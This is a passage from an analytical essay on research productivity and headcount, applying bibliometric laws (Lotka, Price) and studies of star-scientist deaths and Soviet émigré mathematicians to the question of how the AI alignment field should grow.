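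Ekerdt and Wu call these results "suggestive" and stress that other explanations are possible. An inventor's cohort and experience are both measured from the first patent, so no method can fully separate the effects of cohort, calendar year and experience. The 2010s inventors had 1.9 years of experience on average, compared with 2.2 for the 1980s inventors. The 2.2 figure is probably too low because the records begin in 1976. A growing burden of knowledge could produce the same pattern if a year of experience now gets an inventor less far than it used to. The patent check therefore can't show whether the cause is weaker recruits or harder problems, which was its purpose.

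Ekerdt and Wu give strong reason to doubt that researchers today are as able on average as those of 1960, but the exact figure of one half deserves much less confidence.

### Signs of each cause in alignment

Total output and headcount alone would not show which cause was at work in alignment, but following the same people over several years might.

| Cause | Established researchers | Newcomers, at the same career stage | Remedy |
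|---|---|---|---|
| Harder problems | Produce less each year, even if the field stops growing | Produce less and take longer to start | Better tools and teaching, or simply more labour |
| Duplicated work | Produce less when the field grows, and recover if people spread out | Produce less, by about as much | Coordination |
| Weaker recruits | Produce as much as before | Produce less with each intake | Selection |

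Alignment problems could get harder, regardless of φ, if new AI systems make old methods obsolete. The equation links difficulty to the field's own stock of ideas, but the field would then have to rebuild part of that stock. Output per researcher could fall even if φ were high and headcount constant. More people would still help, except where the steps of the work must be done in sequence.

Duplication would show up as several groups publishing nearly the same result within a few months. It is presumably worst in popular areas, so a new researcher in interpretability is much more likely to repeat someone else's work than one in agent foundations. The easiest ways to reduce it are to announce projects early, publish failures and steer newcomers towards neglected problems. Company researchers can't do all of this because some of their work is confidential, so two companies could solve the same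 problem without either finding out.

Some repeated work is useful, though. If a company is about to rely on a safety test, it is worth having a second team try to break it, even though this adds no new idea. A low λ in alignment would therefore somewhat exaggerate the loss from duplication, because a count of new ideas leaves out the value of checking old ones.

If weak recruitment is the problem, funders gain from choosing people better. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) estimated researchers' productivity from a national survey and found a very skewed distribution, with substantial gains from new ways of identifying talented scientists. But rejecting weaker applicants raises average productivity without necessarily raising total output, since a below-average recruit can still add to it.

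### Whether alignment's recruits are getting weaker

The American result may not apply directly to alignment, since a field that has doubled since 2022 has not necessarily lowered its standards. An invented example shows when growth would lower them. Suppose that 10,000 people could do alignment research, and that someone one standard deviation above the average gets about 65% more done. If the field first takes the best 100 and later grows to the best 1,000, average ability falls by about 36%. Ten times as many researchers then supply about 6.4 times the research labour, and the last person to join is still about 77% as able as the new average.

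The example assumes that the field recruits the best people first. Average ability would have stayed the same if both the first 100 and the next 900 had joined for reasons unrelated to ability, or if the pool of willing people had grown tenfold along with the field.

Early alignment probably resembled the second case more than the first. The field offered few jobs and little prestige, so people joined mainly because they were worried about AI or found the questions interesting. Some were extremely able, but the field had not picked them from a large group of applicants. It can now be more selective, and large AI companies offer salaries and standing that should attract able people who would have gone elsewhere ten years ago, so the average recruit may well have improved.

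Ekerdt and Wu's main mechanism also barely applies to alignment research. Most of the decline they find comes from the expansion of college education, and nearly all alignment researchers would have gone to college anyway. The field is far from exhausting the general supply of talent. Even 1,200 people would be less than 0.1% of the roughly two million researchers that Ekerdt and Wu's figures imply for the United States alone.

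The relevant pool is smaller than that, however. Alignment needs people who have strong technical skills, care about the problem and will turn down other work in AI, and there may not be many of them. Higher pay enlarges the pool but also changes who is in it. Someone who comes for the salary may be an excellent engineer with little interest in whether a project reduces risk. An early enthusiast with weaker skills may have been better at choosing what to work on. If good judgement about problems is scarcer than technical skill, the field could be recruiting people with better CVs and getting less useful work from each of them.

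Impressions from inside the field are a poor guide to whether recruits are getting weaker, because veterans will tend to look better than newcomers even if recruitment has not changed. *Publish or Perish* (2023), a study of 5.6 million biomedical articles, found that abler authors have longer publishing careers, so young researchers are less able on average than those who have lasted. Most of the weaker recruits of 2018 have left alignment by now, while those of 2026 are still there. A fair comparison would judge every intake on its first two or three years.

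Training programmes are well placed to make that comparison, since they see hundreds of applicants and could reuse some test questions every year. Funders could also compare movers with stayers, as Ekerdt and Wu did, by looking at how productive people were in alignment before they left for other AI jobs. If the leavers were weaker than those who stayed, the marginal alignment researcher is probably below average and further growth will lower the average. But if some of the best researchers are leaving for better pay, higher salaries could both enlarge the field and raise its average ability.

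## Measuring how much output comes from the top few: Price's law and Lotka's law

How much a weaker intake harms a field depends on how unequally productive its researchers are. It hardly matters who joins if everyone produces about the same amount, but if a handful of people produce most of the work, missing one of them could reduce output more than losing dozens of others. Lotka's law and Price's law are formulas for this inequality, and both have come up in arguments about the size of the alignment field.

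### Lotka's law

Alfred Lotka, a mathematician and statistician, wanted to know how much people "of different calibre" contribute to scientific progress. In *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity* (Lotka, 1926), he counted entries in the index of *Chemical Abstracts*, which covered nearly all the chemistry papers from 1907 to 1916. He included only the 6,891 chemists whose surnames began with A or B, and credited each joint paper only to its senior author. Of these chemists, 3,991 had one paper, 1,059 had two, 493 had three, and one had 346.

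The number of authors with x papers, y(x), roughly followed the formula

y(x) = C / x^n

where C is the number of authors with exactly one paper and n is a constant, the exponent. If n is 2, a quarter as many authors write two papers as write one, and a ninth as many write three. The fractions 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on add up to π²/6, so authors with a single paper should make up 6/π², or about 61%, of the total. Among Lotka's chemists they made up 58%, and the exponent that fitted best was 1.89. A higher exponent means fewer very prolific authors, so output is less concentrated.

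Lotka repeated the count with Felix Auerbach's history of physics up to 1900, which listed only outstanding contributions. For the 1,325 physicists in it, the exponent was 2.02, and 59% of them appeared once. Lotka was surprised that a list of nearly everything and a list of the best work gave such similar results.

### Price's law

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, put forward the other formula in his 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science*. He conjectured that half of a field's papers come from the square root of its number of authors. With N authors, and R(r) for the number of papers by the r most productive of them,

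R(√N) = ½ × R(N)

Under Price's law, the top 10 authors in a field of 100 would write half of the papers, as would the top 100 in a field of 10,000. The share of authors who write half of the papers therefore falls from 10% to 1% as the field grows, which is why people who doubt that headcount matters tend to like the law.

Allison, Price and three co-authors compared the two laws in 1976 and found that neither implies the other, though they don't contradict each other either. Egghe and Rousseau (1986), in *A characterization of distributions which satisfy Price's Law*, worked out more exactly when both can hold. They used a general version of Price's law, in which N^0.5 authors write half of the papers, N^0.8 authors write 80%, and so on. It holds exactly only if

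R(r) = A × log r

where A is a constant for the group of authors in question.

Lotka's law with an exponent of 2 comes close to Price's law if nothing limits how many papers one person can write. In a field of 10,000 authors, the most prolific would then have about 6,000 papers, and the top 100 would have written roughly half of the total. If the most prolific author has only about 80 papers, Egghe and Rousseau's result is that N^0.75 authors, or about 1,000 of the 10,000, write half of the papers. Price's law is therefore an extreme case of Lotka's law that requires far more papers from the top authors than real people write.

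### How well the two laws fit

Lotka's own tables are enough to cast doubt on Price's law.

| | Authors | Square root | Share of output from that many top authors | Authors needed for half of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemists, all papers | 6,891 | 83 | 18% | about 600 (9%) |
| Physicists, outstanding contributions | 1,325 | 36 | 22% | about 180 (13%) |

Later tests also failed to support Price's law. Glänzel and Schubert (1985), in *Price distribution*, derived the exact distribution that would satisfy the law and found no evidence that publication records follow it. Nicholls (1988) tested 50 data sets and found that the top square root of authors wrote well under half of the papers. In some of them, authors with a single paper wrote more than half of the total. In *Price and Rousseau*, a 2002 message to a mailing list for bibliometricians, Rousseau quoted his textbook's description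 of the law as "too simple".

Lotka's law has fitted the data much better. Nicholls found that an exponent of about 2.5 fitted the sciences and humanities well, and an exponent of about 3 fitted the social sciences. In his earlier doctoral thesis, *The Lotka Hypothesis And Bibliometric Methodology* (Nicholls, 1987), he reanalysed previous studies with one consistent method and called the model "surprisingly well-fitting, general and stable". *Patterns of Productivity in the Finance Literature* (Chung and Cox, 1990) found an exponent of 2 across a large collection of finance journals and 1.95 to 3.26 within single journals. In economics, *Patterns of Research Output and Author Concentration in the Economics Literature* (Cox and Chung, 1991) found 1.84 for a large collection and 2.04 to 3.11 for single journals.

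The exponent depends on how many journals the count covers. A prolific economist spreads papers over many journals, so a count from any one journal makes economists' output look more equal than it is. The same would apply to a count of posts on one forum.

Lotka's law also fits the data less well than it may seem. Coile (1978), in *Lotka's Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity*, rechecked claims that the law held for authors in the journal *Technology and Culture* and for writers on map librarianship. After he removed co-authors and used the full formula, the law fit neither group. In *Technology and Culture*, 76% of authors wrote a single article, whereas the law with an exponent of 2 predicts 61%. An exponent of about 2.6 would have predicted 76%, so this result counts more against the inverse-square version than against the general formula.

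Lotka fitted his line for chemists only to those with up to 30 papers. This excluded 71 chemists, who were 1% of the authors but wrote 17% of the papers. Bensman and Smolinsky (2017), in *Lotka's inverse square law of scientific productivity*, criticised him for cutting off so much of the data. Lotka's law describes the great majority of authors well but is less reliable for the top few, whose share of output is the subject of this section.

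Results also depend on who gets credit for each paper. *Breakdown of the robustness property of Lotka's Law* (1992) proves that splitting each paper among its co-authors does not produce a Lotka distribution. Lotka's table included 346 papers by Abderhalden, whom Lotka suggested setting apart because he had help producing them. A modern laboratory head with a long publication list raises the same problem. Some of what looks like one person's output is the work of twenty others, and that output would fall if they left.

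### Concentration of citations

Papers are only a rough guide to progress, which may be much more concentrated. Nintil's blog post *Newton hypothesis* cites a study by Ioannidis and colleagues of the about 15 million scientists who published between 1996 and 2011. The 1% who published every year accounted for 40% of all papers and 87% of papers with more than 1,000 citations.

This number probably overstates what the 1% did by themselves. If a paper counts towards the group whenever one of its authors belongs to it, a famous paper by a professor in the 1% and nine students outside it is credited entirely to the 1%. The other 99% also include many people who published once as students and left, and others who started or retired partway through the period. Because these people were not full-time researchers for all 16 years, their output is a poor guide to what a full-time hire would add.

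Auerbach's data on physicists are evidence to the contrary, since outstanding contributions were hardly more concentrated among them than ordinary papers were among the chemists. But Auerbach left out every physicist who had contributed nothing outstanding. If he had included them, the top 36 would still have 22% of the contributions but would be a much smaller share of the physicists. Important work is probably more concentrated than papers are, but it is hard to say by how much.

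Careful selection does not seem to remove the inequality. In 1957, the physicist William Shockley studied publications and patents at two American national laboratories, Los Alamos and Brookhaven. Nintil describes both as already high-performing, yet Shockley found that most of their scientists published very little and a few published a great deal.

### Talent and luck

Price (1976), in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*, showed that a few researchers can produce a large share of the output even if they are no more able than the rest. In his simplest model, each researcher is an urn with one red ball and one black ball. Drawing the red ball is a success, such as a published paper, and adds another red ball to the urn. Drawing the black ball ends the run. Half of the urns fail on the first draw. Of those that succeed, two-thirds succeed again, and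 three-quarters of those succeed a third time, because each success makes the next one more likely.

Out of N urns, the expected number with exactly n successes is

N / ((n + 1) × (n + 2))

For large n this is close to N / n², which is Lotka's law with an exponent of 2. A few urns end up with very high scores even though all started out identical.

Researchers differ in ability, so "success breeds success" cannot be the full explanation. But a very uneven record of output fits both that explanation and differences in ability, and Lotka warned that the shape of his curve is little guide to its cause. The difference matters to funders, who should look for able people early if ability explains the record. If success breeds success, a good part of the gap comes from early funding, good colleagues and reputation, and money could give those advantages to more people.

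### The Alignment Forum

McAleese's 2022 count of people working on alignment is the clearest application of these laws to the field. He first used Price's law, which implies that 20 of the 400 people he counted would produce half of the progress. He reasoned that if the number of researchers grew exponentially, the field's total productivity would grow only linearly. If that were right, a funder would have to keep doubling the field to get equal increases in yearly output.

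A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that Price's law was a poor fit, citing Nicholls, and Chung and Cox, and recommended Lotka's law. McAleese rewrote the passage. He counted how many posts each author had published on the Alignment Forum in the previous six months and found that an exponent of 2.3 fitted best, with about 80 authors posting once. He doubled C to 160 and added up the posts again. The table below shows the same sum, with the curve cut off at ten posts per author.

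| Posts per author | Authors (C = 80) | Posts | Authors (C = 160) | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 160 | 160 |
| 2 | 16 | 32 | 32 | 65 |
| 3 | 6 | 19 | 13 | 38 |
| 4 | 3 | 13 | 7 | 26 |
| 5 to 10 | 6 | 38 | 12 | 76 |
| Total (before rounding) | 112 | 183 | 223 | 366 |

Twice as many authors write twice as many posts. McAleese concluded that if the field grew fivefold, its yearly output of posts and papers would grow about fivefold. He added that more posts would not necessarily mean faster progress, but thought a larger field should also have more talented people.

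On these figures, the forum is much less concentrated than under Price's law. The top 11 of the 112 authors would have written about 31% of the posts, and it would take about 26 authors to reach half. The top authors' real share was probably somewhat higher, because the table stops at ten posts and leaves out anyone like the independent researcher John Wentworth, an outlier far to the right on McAleese's chart. Counting the work that researchers also publish at conferences or inside companies would add to the inequality, as counting more than one journal does for economists.

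### Why shares do not determine growth

McAleese was right to drop Price's law, but his original conclusion would not have followed even if the law had been true. The law describes how output is divided among researchers at one moment, not how large the total is or how the total changes when people join.

His arithmetic also needed an extra assumption that he did not state. Suppose the average member of the top group always produces q units, however large the group gets. The top √N people then produce q√N, and since that is half of the output,

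Y = 2 × q × √N

On this assumption, output grows with the square root of headcount rather than its logarithm, so doubling the field raises output by 41%. If headcount grows by 28% a year, as McAleese estimated, output grows by about 13% a year, which is slower but still exponential.

Logarithmic growth requires a stronger assumption. In Egghe and Rousseau's formula, total output is A × log N, and A must stay the same as the field grows. But A is constant only for a given group of authors, and Price's law doesn't require it to stay the same when new people join. Keeping A fixed means that every existing researcher produces exactly as much as before, and every newcomer ranks below all of them.

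Suppose a field of 400 people produces 400 units, then grows to 1,600 people, and follows Price's law exactly at both sizes. The top group grows from 20 people to 40. At the start, its members average 10 units each.

| What stays the same as the field grows | Total output at 1,600 people | Average in the top group | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output across the whole field | 1,600 | 20 | 1 |
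| Average output in the top group | 800 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Output at each rank | 493 | 6.2 | 0.15 |

The elasticity of total output with respect to the number of researchers ranges from 0.15 to 1, even though in every case half of the output comes from a group whose size is the square root of the total number of researchers. Measuring concentration more precisely would therefore not narrow this range. Price's own urn model has an elasticity slightly above 1. Its average number of successes per urn rises with the logarithm of the number of urns, so doubling the urns slightly more than doubles total output.

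Price's law is also inconsistent when the boundaries of a field change. The blog post *Price's law is not intensive* (2021) gives the example of ten identical, separate fields with 400 authors each. Under the law, 20 people write half of the papers in each field, so 200 people write half of the papers in all ten. If the ten are treated as one field of 4,000 authors, the law implies that only 63 people write half. It can't hold for both the separate fields and the combined one. Alignment could be counted as one field, or interpretability, evaluations and agent foundations could be counted as three, and an argument for hiring fewer people should not depend on that choice.

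### Who joins next

Lotka's law does not prove the case for hiring either. In McAleese's calculation, output doubles because he doubled C and kept the exponent at 2.3, which assumes that the new authors have the same mix of habits and abilities as the old ones. Like the invented field whose 10 stars became 20, the calculation shows that heavy concentration is compatible with constant returns, but it can't show that alignment has constant returns.

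The assumption fails if the most able people joined first. In the worst case for the forum, the next 112 authors would write one post each. Posts would rise from 183 to 295, or by 61%, an elasticity of 0.69. That increase is still sizable because a large part of the forum's posts comes from people who post once or twice.

In the same worst case, output grows much less if it is measured by a more concentrated quantity, such as the number of highly cited papers. One percent of scientists accounted for 87% of the most cited papers, so doubling the number of scientists by adding only people like the other 99% would raise the number of those papers by about 13%, an elasticity of 0.18. The kind of person who joins next therefore matters far more if progress in alignment depends on a few major insights than if it depends on many modest results.

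A milder composition effect gives an intermediate result. If doubling the forum's authors raised the exponent from 2.3 to 2.6, posts would increase by about 78%, an elasticity of 0.83. A strong composition effect seems unlikely so far, given how unselective early recruitment was, but nobody has measured it.

This would be fairly easy to check by repeating McAleese's fit for each year since 2022. If the number of single-post authors had grown while the exponent stayed near 2.3, the newer authors would be about as prolific as the older ones. A rising exponent would suggest that they were less prolific, or that prolific people had started to publish elsewhere, which is a real possibility now that companies employ more of the field. A count across papers, company reports and posts would help distinguish between these explanations. No such count seems to exist for 2025 or 2026, and McAleese's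 2025 update counts people at organisations, not their individual output.

Anyone who does this should allow for how new most of the field is. The commenter who corrected McAleese also said that newcomers may take years to become core researchers, in which case output would lag headcount. At 26% growth a year, half of the field joined within the past three years. Comparing lifetime output would make these newer researchers look far less productive than the veterans, mostly because they have had less time.

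## Testing whether leading researchers can be replaced

Economists can't tell from publication records how much a field would lose without its most productive researchers, because others might have made the same discoveries a little later. They would need to compare the same field with and without those researchers. They have come closest by studying events that removed or added scientists for reasons unrelated to their research, including sudden deaths, the Nazi purge of German universities and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

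### Losing a coauthor or a supervisor

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang identified 10,349 American life scientists, roughly 5% of the profession, who stood out for their funding, citations, patents or prizes. Of these "stars", 112 died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. They left an average of 47 coauthors each on the faculties of American medical schools. The economists compared nearly all of these coauthors with similar scientists whose own star collaborators were still alive. They measured output by the number of papers published, weighting each paper by how often other scientists cite its journal.

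After the death, coauthors' yearly output fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group, or by about 5% excluding papers they wrote with the star. The loss took three or four years to show clearly, and output showed no sign of recovering. Across 47 coauthors, a loss of 5 to 8% equals the output of two to four average coauthors, in addition to the loss of the star's own work.

Unfinished joint projects can't explain much of the decline, since the average coauthor had last published with the star nine years earlier. Lost access to money doesn't seem to explain it either. The decline was not noticeably larger for coauthors of stars who had sat on grant panels at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, than for other stars' coauthors. It was also no larger for former trainees than for other coauthors.

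The topic of a coauthor's research mattered more. Output fell by about 17% for the quarter of coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's, compared with about 6% for the rest. Working at the same institution made no detectable difference. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had mainly lost a source of ideas, but acknowledged that they had not ruled out other advantages, such as a star's influence with journal editors. The gap between close and distant topics is only just statistically significant, but later work with a similar design found a similar pattern. *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity* (Si and Wang, 2026) found that high-quality output fell significantly only among coauthors who were intellectually close to the scientist who died.

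Doctoral students seem to depend on leading researchers more than established colleagues do. Between 1933 and 1934, the Nazis dismissed about 18% of Germany's mathematics professors, according to Times Higher Education. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) used these dismissals to estimate how the quality of a department's professors affected its doctoral students. An increase of one standard deviation in that quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, of becoming a full professor by 10 points, and of ever having their work cited by 16 points. Careers suffered most among students who had lost highly cited supervisors.

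*Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2012) followed scientists at all German universities from 1925 to 1938 and found that losing colleagues, even very eminent ones, did not reduce the output of the professors who kept their posts in the same department. An earlier draft (2009) also reported a strong effect among coauthors, which fits the biomedical results, but the abstract of the published version mentions only the lack of an effect within departments. An established scientist apparently gains little from having an eminent colleague in the same department, unless they also work together or on the same questions.

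### Who takes over a dead star's subfield

Studies of coauthors leave out everyone who never worked with the star, so Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, followed whole subfields. They studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, some suddenly and some after long illnesses. For each paper that a star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, they used an algorithm from PubMed, the main database of medical research, to find the papers closest to it in topic, and they counted each of these clusters as a subfield. The median subfield had about 60 papers when the star died. They compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars were alive.

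| Papers in the subfield, excluding the star's own | Change after the death |
|---|---|
| All papers | +5% (imprecise) |
| By the star's former coauthors | −21% |
| By everyone else | +9% |
| By everyone else, in the most-cited 1% of papers published that year | +38% |
| By everyone else, in the least-cited 25% | −3% (indistinguishable from zero) |

The new papers came mainly from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, not from the star's established rivals. These newcomers worked on the subfield's main questions but cited more recent research and more research from outside the subfield. Most of the growth came from papers that did not cite the star.

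Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. There is little evidence that the stars deliberately kept them out, since only three of the 452 stars had sat on an NIH grant panel in their last five years and only three had edited a journal. After a star's death, papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% in the subfields of the more heavily cited stars and by about 4% in those of the less cited. Entry also seemed weaker where the star's surviving collaborators sat on grant panels or formed a close-knit group, but many of these differences could be due to chance.

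At least part of the pattern could have a more innocent explanation. Outsiders may avoid a problem while a faster and better-equipped scientist is working on it, because they would only duplicate that scientist's work, and take it up after the star dies. The surge in highly cited papers suggests that the subfields had also been missing some good ideas, but the two explanations are hard to separate with publication data.

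The subfield grew even though the star's former coauthors contributed less to it, because they wrote only about 11% of its papers. The 9% rise in everyone else's contribution outweighed the 21% fall in theirs. The 5% total rise leaves out the papers that the star would have written. The entrants' overall output did not rise, so they must have written fewer papers in the subfields they came from. A subfield can thus replace its leader fairly well, at least in number of papers, but science as a whole loses the star's work and part of the coauthors' work.

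The timing of the deaths makes stars look easier to replace than they were over their whole careers. The subfields that gained most were those where the star's work had been losing momentum in the years before death. The median age at death in the sample was 61, and a star who died at that age may have opened up the subfield at 40, when nobody else could have done it. However, stars who died younger account for most of the growth, so the result does not come only from professors who stayed too long.

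### A sudden influx of mathematicians

The collapse of the Soviet Union is the closest example of a sudden rise in the number of researchers. For most of the Soviet period, the government restricted contact with foreign scientists, and Soviet mathematicians developed different specialities from Americans. In the late 1980s, they published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper on the subject, but only 0.06 for every American paper in statistics. After the collapse, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and many settled in the United States. Americans who worked on Soviet specialities suddenly had many able new colleagues, while those in other fields had hardly any.

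Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, compared the two groups using a database covering 70 years of mathematical publications. The Americans whose work overlapped most with Soviet research published less after 1992 than expected from their earlier careers. They became less likely to write a paper of the highest impact and more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing. The émigrés' output roughly made up for the loss, with no evidence of a large increase in the total.

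The effect on students was also mixed. Students with émigré advisers were more productive over their careers than other students at the same universities. Students of Americans with Soviet-like research programmes did worse, and their losses outweighed the gains.

Some American mathematicians had expected much more. Persi Diaconis of Harvard told the *New York Times* in 1990 that contact with the Soviet visitors had "been fantastic". He may well have been right about the ideas, since people can learn a lot from new colleagues and still lose jobs or journal space to them. Borjas and Doran attribute the losses to competition for limited university posts, journal space and attention. Mathematicians in countries that received few émigrés could still face more competition in international journals.

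A large rise in the supply of researchers with little change in total output suggests an elasticity near zero only if headcount also rose and output was measured well. If the number of posts is fixed, an influx forces out some existing researchers, so headcount rises little. If journals don't print many more papers, the number published is a poor measure of total output. The American experience is therefore good evidence about adding researchers without adding posts or places to publish, but much weaker evidence about adding all three.

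This evidence also counts against hiring stars at least as much as against hiring many ordinary researchers. The émigrés included some of the best mathematicians in the world, but total output did not grow much. A funder who recruits an eminent researcher into a field with a fixed number of posts may mostly change who writes the papers.

### The Ortega hypothesis

All of these studies concern eminent scientists, so they leave open how much other scientists contribute. According to the Ortega hypothesis, the many small results of ordinary scientists make the great discoveries possible. It is named after the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, although he seems to have thought that geniuses did most of the important work and that ordinary scientists were needed mainly for routine laboratory tasks.

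In *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested whether important work in physics builds on small contributions. If it did, physicists should have cited a wide range of work by little-known colleagues. The Coles found instead that later discoveries built on the work of a relatively small number of physicists. Even fairly minor papers drew disproportionately on the work of eminent scientists.

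Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, later repeated this kind of test across the sciences. In every field, highly cited papers cited other highly cited papers more often than moderately cited papers did. They took this as support for the "Newton hypothesis", that major advances build mainly on earlier major advances, if citations are a fair proxy for impact.

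The weak point of both studies is that citations may not fairly measure researchers' contributions. Scientists cite the paper that introduced an idea, but often not the people who maintained the equipment, cleaned the data or showed that other approaches didn't work. Necessary work can therefore receive few citations. Scientists also copy references from one another, so a famous paper can collect citations from people who never needed it.

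Even perfect citation data would not show who was replaceable. If most important work in a subfield rests on ten papers by three people, the data cannot show who would have written those papers if the three had gone into another field. The 2019 study of subfields comes closer to an answer. After a star's death, people with little record in the subfield wrote more of its most-cited papers. These entrants may have been very able, and they were not necessarily beginners, so the study is no evidence that an average scientist would do. It does suggest that a few papers can matter far more than the rest without their authors being indispensable. That weakens the inference from concentrated output, as described by Lotka's law, to a small set of irreplaceable people.

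Testing the Ortega hypothesis directly would require removing many ordinary scientists from a field while leaving the leading ones in place. None of these events did that. The Nazi purge removed some of the most eminent professors, the deaths studied were all of eminent people, and the Soviet emigration added researchers. The hypothesis therefore looks doubtful as an account of which papers later scientists build on, but we can learn much less from the evidence about how the leading scientists would have managed with fewer people around them.

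### What carries over to alignment

There may be no comparable study of alignment, and one based on deaths would be close to impossible. About 1.1% of the elite life scientists in *Superstar Extinction* died in circumstances that met the study's conditions over 25 years. If the leading 5% of alignment researchers are 30 to 60 people, the same rate gives less than one expected death of this kind in 25 years. Economists could instead study leading researchers who change employers. But people choose when to leave, sometimes because their team is already in trouble, so a fall in their colleagues' output would not show that the departure caused it.

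The benefits to close colleagues and students probably carry over to alignment, since they depend on shared problems and training, which matter there at least as much as in medicine or mathematics. The benefit to students may matter even more, because many people in the field are new, at roughly the stage of Waldinger's doctoral students, and how much they achieve could depend heavily on who supervises them. Good supervisors' available time may then limit how quickly the field can usefully grow. However, Waldinger studied the effect of professors' quality, not the number of students each one had, so his results don't show how many newcomers one supervisor can take on.

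Whether leading alignment researchers also deter newcomers is harder to judge. The life scientists who died had long careers behind them and worked in settled subfields, while alignment has had little time to develop such figures. Azoulay and colleagues point out that some gatekeeping may even help a field early on, because people who share assumptions and methods can build on one another's results. Alignment could use more of this common ground, since its researchers disagree about what "aligned" means. But if the shared assumptions are wrong, a young field has more to lose from discouraging outsiders, because it has had less time to discover the mistake.

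After the deaths of star scientists with above-median NIH funding, papers by non-collaborators in their subfields rose by about 18%, compared with about 1% after the deaths of less-funded stars. This should worry a funder who plans to give most of the money to a few proven people. The difference doesn't prove that money deterred the non-collaborators, since well-funded scientists are usually eminent in other ways. But it does suggest setting aside part of the budget for people who disagree with the current leaders, which would cost little and wouldn't require deciding in advance whether the leaders are wrong.

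Alignment is in a better position than American mathematics was in 1992, because the number of jobs is not fixed. A grant or a new company team usually creates a position, so a newcomer rarely displaces an incumbent. But supervision, computing power and the attention of the few people at AI companies who decide which methods to use are still scarce. If a thousand more researchers competed for those people's attention, some good work would go unread, much as the influx of papers in mathematics left less room in journals.

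The value of newcomers also depends on where they come from. Outsiders who entered a dead star's subfield did less work in other subfields, so science as a whole did not gain. A funder of alignment can mostly ignore that loss if the newcomers would otherwise have worked on advertising software. But a researcher who moves from a tiny area such as agent foundations to interpretability may set back the first area more than they advance the second.

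Leaders are probably hardest to replace in company research. Azoulay and colleagues caution that they studied only academic life science, and that insiders are likely to succeed a leader where research needs expensive, specialised equipment. Access to a company's unreleased models is a similar barrier. If the head of a company's interpretability team leaves, a university researcher with a better idea can't start working on those models, whereas an outsider could enter a biomedical subfield by publishing a paper. The company may promote someone capable, but that person will often come from the same team and share its approach. Outsiders can step in much more easily in agent foundations and other work that needs little more than published results and modest computing power, as long as someone funds them.

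## Checking whether large fields slow down

An outsider's better idea changes little unless other researchers notice it, and they may be less likely to notice it as a field grows, because everyone has more to read. Adding researchers could therefore slow a field down even if the new ones were as able as the rest and no work was duplicated.

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, tested this idea on 90 million papers published from 1960 to 2014 and the 1.8 billion citations among them. The Web of Science, a commercial citation database, sorts these papers into 241 subjects. Chu and Evans measured the size of a field by the number of papers published in a subject in a given year.

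They proposed two mechanisms. One is overload, in which reviewers and readers who face too many papers judge each one by the famous papers it resembles instead of on its merits. Authors learn to present their work as an extension of those papers, and an idea that fits none of them is harder to publish and less likely to find readers. The other is crowding among new ideas, which they compare to sand falling on a pile. When grains fall one at a time and the pile settles in between, a single grain can occasionally start an avalanche across the whole pile, but when sand pours down quickly, many small slides run into one another and none gets far. Similarly, a new idea in a small field can spread over several years as people find it in other papers' references, but in a large field other new ideas keep interrupting that process.

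If they are right, the most-cited papers in large fields should keep their rankings, and new papers should seldom join them. Fewer papers should also be disruptive, meaning that later researchers cite them without also citing the work those papers built on. The data fit all three predictions.

| | 1,000 papers a year | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | – | 0.74 |
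| Median years for a paper to enter the most-cited 0.1%, if it ever does | 9 | – | under 1 |
| Papers that disrupt more than they develop | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| Papers among the most disruptive 5% of all papers | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the top 50 stayed in the same order. The nine years and the single year are the right way round, because in the largest fields a paper becomes famous almost at once or not at all, whereas in small fields it can climb slowly. Citations also became more unequal as fields grew. When electrical engineering grew from about 10,000 to 100,000 papers a year, the share of citations going to the most-cited 1% of papers rose from 8.6% to 16.7%, and the share going to the less-cited half fell from 43.7% to a little over 20%.

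### How much of this is due to size

Large fields also tend to be old, and a field may settle on a fixed set of classics because of its age rather than its size. Chu and Evans's *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* compares the two explanations. After allowing for differences between subjects and between years, a tenfold rise in papers adds about 0.09 to the correlation between successive top-50 lists, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The figures in the table imply about 0.25, so the adjustments remove nearly two-thirds of the apparent effect of size. Chu and Evans say they can't rule out other causes.

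Some of the rest could be chance. In a subject with 1,000 papers a year, many papers in the top 50 are probably only a few citations apart, so a few chance citations would reorder the list every year. The gaps are much wider with 100,000 papers, so the list would look more stable even if readers behaved the same way.

Another possibility is that the top papers describe standard methods, which collect more citations as more people use them. Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) rejects this explanation for physics because the most-cited articles in *Applied Physics Letters* are not methods papers. The explanation is more plausible for molecular biology, where one paper has been the most cited every year since 1982 and describes a way to measure small quantities of protein. Chu and Evans agree that the field has hardly stagnated since then.

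Their subjects are also very broad. The Web of Science groups together specialities that each have their own classics, and progress may now happen within those specialities. Joshua Graff Zivin, one of the economists who studied the deaths of star scientists, said in Axios's *New ideas are struggling to emerge from the sea of science* (2021) that it was still unclear how to define either novelty or a field.

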